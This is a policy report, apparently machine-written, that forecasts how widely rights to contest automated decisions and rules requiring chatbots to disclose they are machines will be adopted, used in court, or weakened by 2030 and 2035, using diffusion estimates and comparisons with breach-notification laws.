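A reviewer who approves everyone would reverse every wrongful rejection, so a high reversal rate alone doesn't show that reviewers can spot errors. Researchers could give loan officers a set of old applications, some with errors planted in the data, and randomly vary whether the officers see the software's score and the applicant's explanation. If hiding the score led officers to reverse more wrongful rejections without reversing more correct ones, regulators would have a good reason to require reviewers to form their own view before seeing the score.

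### How people react to disclosure

There is clear evidence that telling people they are dealing with a machine can change what they do. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment on more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as the company's proficient staff. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers saw the same chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it made this disclosure.

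That result can support either side. Customers evidently wanted to know, since so many acted differently once they did. But some may have turned down a product that suited them because they were prejudiced against the caller. The study also shows why companies might hide or delay a disclosure that costs almost nothing to add, since they could lose most of their sales by making it.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, found a similar effect in a game where two players do best by trusting each other. Software was better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a machine. Both experiments took place before capable chatbots were common. People who now use chatbots every day may react much less, and repeating the sales experiment would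 test this.

Neither experiment is very relevant to companion chatbots, whose users generally know they are talking to software. For these users, the question is whether repeated reminders reduce dependence, and no published field trial seems to have tested the three-hour interval that many American states chose. A provider could randomly assign adult users outside those states to receive reminders every hour, every three hours or never, and compare their loneliness and hours of use after two months. It should also report how many people ever talk for three hours without a break, because the interval makes little difference if hardly anyone does.

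It is also unclear how well the new AI rules are followed. Most of them are very recent, and no public audit of Article 50 or of the state chatbot laws appears to exist yet. The nearest precedent is a study of a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had students check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the other employers were breaking it.

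Chatbot disclosure rules will be harder to audit. Auditors can easily count the chatbots that identify themselves, but from the outside they can't distinguish a chatbot that passes for a human from a human employee, who has nothing to disclose. Test conversations will therefore miss the worst violations unless regulators also demand companies' records of which conversations software handled.

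## A forecast for the two AI rights

After a right first appears, more jurisdictions may adopt it, some may let individuals enforce it in court, and some may later weaken it. These trends can diverge. Brazil, for example, adopted a right to contest automated decisions in 2018 but removed the guarantee of a human reviewer the same year. The forecasts below therefore treat adoption, individual claims and survival separately, for the end of 2030 and the end of 2035.

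All the estimates are this report's own. Each range should contain the true figure about four times in five. The figures are given to the last digit so that readers can check the arithmetic, but they are much less precise than that digit implies.

### How many laws already contain the right to contest

Legislatures usually write this right into a data protection law, so those laws are the natural comparison. Greenleaf's November 2025 total was 174 jurisdictions with such a law. If that total keeps growing by 5.4 a year, it will reach about 180 by the end of 2026, leaving about 51 of his 231 jurisdictions without one.

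Thirty of the 180 countries, the EU's members plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, apply the GDPR, and all of them have the right. The best evidence for the other 150 is Djeffal's survey, in which 14 of the 17 countries other than Liechtenstein had some rule. That share is probably too high for the rest of the world, so an estimate of half seems reasonable, with a range of 40% to 60%. This gives a starting count of 30 + 75 = 105, with a range of 90 to 120.

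### The pace of revision

The total can grow when a country includes the right in its first data protection law or adds it to an existing one. According to Greenleaf, revisions now matter more, so the forecast depends heavily on how often countries revise their laws.

Benin and Singapore each took eight years to make a major revision. South Korea took 12 years to add its right to refuse automated decisions, and Quebec took more than 20 to add its version. These gaps suggest that a law gets a major revision about every 12 years, which means about 8% of laws are revised each year. South Korea and Quebec added the right when they revised their laws, while Japan and Singapore did not. That is half of these four, but the true share is probably lower because countries that added the right attract more attention from researchers. If a third of revisions add the right, about 2.7% of the laws without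 it (8% × 1/3) gain it each year.

The expected count after t years is

C(t) = C₀ + G[1 − (1 − m)ᵗ] + sU[1 − (1 − h)ᵗ],

where C₀ is the starting count, G is the number of data protection laws without the right, and m is the yearly chance that such a law gains it. U is the 51 jurisdictions with no law, h is the yearly chance that one of them passes its first, and s is the share of first laws that contain the right. The central value of h is the hazard rate of about 7% since 2020.

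| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₀, jurisdictions with the right at the end of 2026 | 90 | 105 | 120 |
| G, data protection laws without it | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| m, yearly chance that such a law gains it | 1% | 2.7% | 5% |
| h, yearly chance of a first law | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| s, share of first laws with the right | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **Count at the end of 2030** | **97** | **120** | **145** |
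| **Count at the end of 2035** | **104** | **136** | **167** |

In the central case, revisions add 75 × (1 − 0.973⁴) = 7.8 jurisdictions by 2030, and first laws add 0.6 × 51 × (1 − 0.93⁴) = 7.7. This expected growth of 15 or 16 is half the gap between the low and high starting counts. Reading a random sample of 60 existing laws would therefore improve the 2030 forecast more than any better theory of diffusion.

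### Who could enforce the right to contest, and whether it would survive

Six of the nine versions compared earlier are national or EU laws, and all six let the affected person go to court. But these are prominent laws, and smaller countries may leave more of the enforcement to a regulator that barely functions. If 75% of the jurisdictions with the right let people enforce it themselves (range 60% to 90%), there would be 90 such jurisdictions in 2030 (58 to 131) and 102 in 2035 (62 to 150).

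Survival is harder to estimate because one decision in Brussels affects 30 countries. For the 75 other jurisdictions that have the right now, the rate of revision is again a guide. If 8% of laws undergo a major revision each year and three in ten of those revisions weaken the right, 2.4% of laws are weakened each year. At that rate, 75 × 0.976⁴ = 68 jurisdictions would still have the right at full strength in 2030, and 60 would in 2035. The nine versions suggest a higher rate of 6% a year, since Brazil, the United Kingdom and Colorado weakened theirs in about 49 combined years of existence. At 6%, 59 jurisdictions would still have the right at full strength in 2030 and 43 in 2035. At 1%, 72 would in 2030 and 69 in 2035.

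The 30 countries under the EU rule will probably either all keep it as it is or all lose part of it. There is perhaps a 60% chance that the final law will widen Article 22's contract exception. If it does, about 68 of today's 105 jurisdictions will have an unweakened right in 2030. If it doesn't, about 98 will. The average weighted by probability is 80, but that is one of the least likely results.

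The EU could also weaken the right indirectly. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would let companies refuse a request for access to personal data if they can demonstrate an "abusive intention" behind it. People often need that access to find out why they were rejected by software. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's proposal weakens data protection rights for all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

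The forecast is more optimistic if the test is only whether people can still challenge individual decisions. Legislators who weakened the right have so far kept some way to do that, so nearly all of the 105 will probably still offer one in 2030.

### Whether a burst of state laws lasts

Machine-disclosure rules are too new to show a trend of their own. In 2025, two of the 46 American states without a rule passed one, a hazard of 4%. In 2026 the hazard was 20%. The forecast depends on which year is more typical.

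Data breach notification laws, which require an organisation to tell people when someone has gained unauthorised access to their data, have a similar history and now exist in every US state. California passed the first in 2002, and no state followed for more than two years. In 2005 a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold consumer data, affected 163,000 people. Arkansas passed an act modelled on California's that March, according to *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, which counted 36 states with such laws by October 2006. Hamilton (2025), in *Red, Blue & Purple Data Breach Laws*, puts the total at 43 by 2008. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reports that 22 states legislated in 2005 alone and that 47 had a law ten years later. Alabama was the last state to adopt one, in 2018, as Dempsey notes in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*.

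| Period | New states | States without a law at the start | Approximate yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 0 | 49 | 0% |
| 2005 | 22 | 49 | 45% |
| January to October 2006 | 13 | 27 | 48% |
| October 2006 to 2008 | 7 | 14 | 27% |
| 2009 to early 2015 | 4 | 7 | 13% |
| Early 2015 to 2018 | 3 | 3 | All adopted |

States kept passing laws after the scandal that started the burst had faded. Adoption slowed after two years, but it never stopped for good, and the most reluctant states eventually joined. In 2018, when Alabama and South Dakota became the last states to pass a law, several others strengthened theirs by widening their scope and adding notification requirements, according to Inside Privacy's *State data breach notification laws 2018 in review*.

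The history of chatbot disclosure laws resembles that of breach laws. California again moved first, years passed with little activity, and then widely reported harm set off a wave. But the wave of breach laws was much faster, reaching 36 states in less than two years, compared with 15 states for disclosure by the end of 2026. Each new breach law also forced companies to reveal more breaches, which may have kept the issue in the news. Chatbots disclosing that they are machines doesn't generate comparable coverage.

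Politics could limit adoption to fewer states this time. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues examined 385 AI bills and found that younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most, while older, poorer and conservative ones introduced far fewer. They expected wealthy Democratic states to keep leading. But their data end in October 2025, before the wave of chatbot laws in Republican states, so politics seems to limit chatbot laws less than AI laws in general. States that legislate next can also copy existing laws, since Eichen and Leong found that all 12 laws they compared share the same basic structure.

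### The disclosure forecast

The central estimate assumes that the hazard declines from its 2026 level in the same proportions as it did for breach laws. There it fell from about 46% during the burst to 27% and then 13%. Applied to a peak of 20%, that gives about 12% a year in 2027 and 2028 and 6% afterwards. Of the 35 states without a rule,

35 × 0.88² × 0.94² = 24

would still have none at the end of 2030, and 24 × 0.94⁵ = 18 at the end of 2035. The high estimate keeps the hazard at 20% throughout, and the low one returns it to 4%, the rate in 2025.

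Individual claims will be less common. At least three of the 15 states, and perhaps Maine as well, let users sue in some circumstances. Data breach laws followed a similar pattern. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that virtually every state lets its attorney general sue but only some give individuals a claim. A reasonable central estimate for the share of laws allowing individual claims seems to be 40%, with a range of 25% to 55%.

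Protection can be just as good when people bring fewer claims. Kesari estimated that letting people sue over data breaches reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%, while requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%.

The central survival estimate is based on the assumption that 3% of existing rules weaken each year, with a range of 1% to 8%. The rate may be higher, since Colorado replaced the act containing its first disclosure rule before the rule took effect, but the history of breach laws suggests a lower one.

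Adoption by countries needs a separate estimate. The 27 EU members, South Korea and Vietnam have already adopted a rule, which leaves 164 other UN members. The low case gives each of them a 0.6% chance per year of adopting one, because two of the 166 countries outside the EU did so in about two years. The central case uses 2%, close to the rate for data protection laws in the 2000s, when drafters already had a European model to copy. The high case uses 5%, the rate for those laws in the 2010s.

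| Machine-disclosure rules | End of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states with any rule | 15 | 26 (20–36) | 32 (26–45) |
| US states where users can sue | about 6 | 10 (5–20) | 13 (6–25) |
| Today's 15 state rules, not weakened | 15 | 13 (11–14) | 11 (7–14) |
| Countries with any national or EU rule | 29 | 42 (33–59) | 56 (38–90) |
| Countries where the rule itself gives users a claim | about 0 | 3 (0–10) | 5 (1–20) |

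The fifth row assumes that one in five new adopters (range one in ten to one in three) will make disclosure a personal right, as Brazil's bill does. The EU's 27 countries again count either all together or not at all. Legislators left the duty in Article 50(1) unchanged when they delayed other parts of the AI Act, so it has perhaps an 85% chance of surviving intact until 2030 and a 70% chance until 2035.

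### Three changes that would alter the forecast

Suppose first that the EU's trade leverage turns out to be weak, because the prospect of an adequacy decision no longer persuades many governments to legislate. The chance that a country passes its first data protection law might then fall from 7% to 4% a year, and the chance that an existing law gains the right to contest might fall from 2.7% to 2%. The second drop is modest because the Commission has never insisted on that right. The forecast for disclosure wouldn't change, because the EU doesn't reward countries for requiring it.

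Reversed trade pressure would do more damage. If governments expected new digital rules to provoke American tariffs, they might copy European data protection law without its provisions on automated decisions. The calculation below lowers m to 1%, h to 4% and s to 40%, and halves the hazard for national disclosure rules to 1%. If the rate of weakening also doubled to about 5%, 61 of the 75 jurisdictions outside the EU group would still have the right to contest, at full strength, in 2030, and 47 would in 2035.

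The third possibility is that Congress overrides state law. The House draft that Roll Call described would probably not affect disclosure rules, but a broader pause would block new state rules from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030. The Senate draft that Stan reported could also void existing state rules.

| Central estimates | Contest, 2030 | Contest, 2035 | Disclosure in US states, 2030 | Disclosure in US states, 2035 | Disclosure by country, 2030 | Disclosure by country, 2035 |
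|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 136 | 26 | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| Weak trade leverage | 115 | 127 | 26 | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| Reversed trade pressure | 111 | 118 | 26 | 32 | 35 | 43 |
| Three-year federal pause | 120 | 136 | 19 | 27 | 42 | 56 |
| Permanent federal override | 120 | 136 | 0 or 50 | 0 or 50 | 42 or 43 | 56 or 57 |

Individual claims would fall along with adoption. For the right to contest, weak leverage would result in 87 claims in 2030 and 95 in 2035, while reversed pressure would result in 83 and 88. Under a three-year pause, users could sue over disclosure in about eight states in 2030 and 11 in 2035.

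If Congress permanently overrides the state rules, it could replace them with a national disclosure duty or with nothing. A national duty would cover every state, but people could sue only if Congress let them. Without a replacement, none of today's 15 rules would survive. Either way, the worldwide total for the right to contest would not change, since it counts no American states, but California and Colorado could lose their versions of that right.

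A permanent override by 2030 seems unlikely, at perhaps 15%. Denford and colleagues report that the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Congress also has a poor record of replacing state privacy rules with a national one.

### A right that stalled in Congress

The clearest example is breach notification. A member of Congress introduced the first federal bill in 2003, but there was still no general federal law in August 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *Security breach notification laws*. Kesari was still discussing proposals for one in 2024, but narrower federal duties cover health data, listed companies and critical infrastructure.

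The success of the state laws may be one reason Congress did not pass a federal one. Dempsey describes the state laws as effectively a nationwide rule, so consumers had less to gain from a federal act. Companies had more to gain because they had to comply with many different laws, but a single standard would have required agreement on how strict it should be. Kesari argues that any federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Disclosure could follow the same path, with nearly every state adopting a rule while Congress debates a national one.

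### Reasons to distrust the comparison

The largest problem is selection bias. Data protection and breach notification are convenient comparisons because they spread widely enough for researchers to compile tables of adoption dates. Researchers seldom compile such tables for rights that stalled after a few adoptions. Even the federal breach bill only partly corrects this bias, because the same right succeeded in the states.

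Versteeg's 108 constitutional rights are a less selective benchmark because they include many that never became common. Their average adoption rate of about 1.5% a year is probably too low for rights that spread through statutes, but it is a reason not to treat 5% as normal. If national disclosure rules are equally likely to follow the central path (56 countries in 2035) or the low one (38), the expected number of countries falls to 47.

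AI also changes faster than pollution or databases did, and legal definitions can lag behind technology. Hamilton found that none of the original state breach laws passed between 2009 and 2016 covered biometric data. Disclosure rules are meant for people who might not realise they are talking to a machine. If people come to assume that every customer service agent is software, the EU's exception for obvious cases could exempt much of what the rule was meant to cover. If people send their own AI agents to negotiate with companies, there may be no human in the conversation to receive the notice. Legislatures could keep adopting disclosure rules after they stop being useful, so a high adoption count would not show that the rules work.

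The EU is also revising Article 22, the model that other countries copy. A country that adopts a weakened version in 2029 would still count toward the adoption forecast. It would also pass the survival test, which covers only later changes to a country's own law. The forecast of 120 jurisdictions could therefore come true while the average right gets weaker.

### Events that should change the estimates

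Some of these events could happen within months. The changes in the last column apply to the central estimates.

| Event | Estimate affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A coded sample finds the right to contest in 40% or 60% of data protection laws outside the EU group | Contest, adoption | Lower or raise 2030 by about 14 |
| The Commission refuses an adequacy decision because a country lacks the right | Contest, adoption | Raise m to 5%, which adds about 11 by 2035 |
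| The final EU text leaves the contract exception alone, or widens it | Contest, survival | Move 2030 to 98, or to 68 |
| Seven or more states pass their first disclosure rule in 2027 | Disclosure, adoption by states | Move 2030 towards 36 |
| At most one state does so | Disclosure, adoption by states | Move 2030 towards 20 |
| An appeals court strikes down repeated reminders as compelled speech | Disclosure, survival | Lower 2030 by the number of states whose reminders the ruling affects |
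| Brazil enacts its AI bill with the disclosure right intact | Disclosure, individual claims | Raise the assumed share of new adopters above a fifth |
| The EU delays its high-risk rules beyond December 2027 | Both rights, adoption abroad | Lower modestly, since there would be less European experience to learn from |

Delaying the EU start date again would require another amending law. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission wanted to tie the date to the completion of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on a fixed date.

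The number of new state rules will probably be the earliest useful signal. The central forecast implies about four in 2027. Most of the 2026 laws passed in the first half of the year, so it should be fairly clear by July 2027 whether the burst is continuing.
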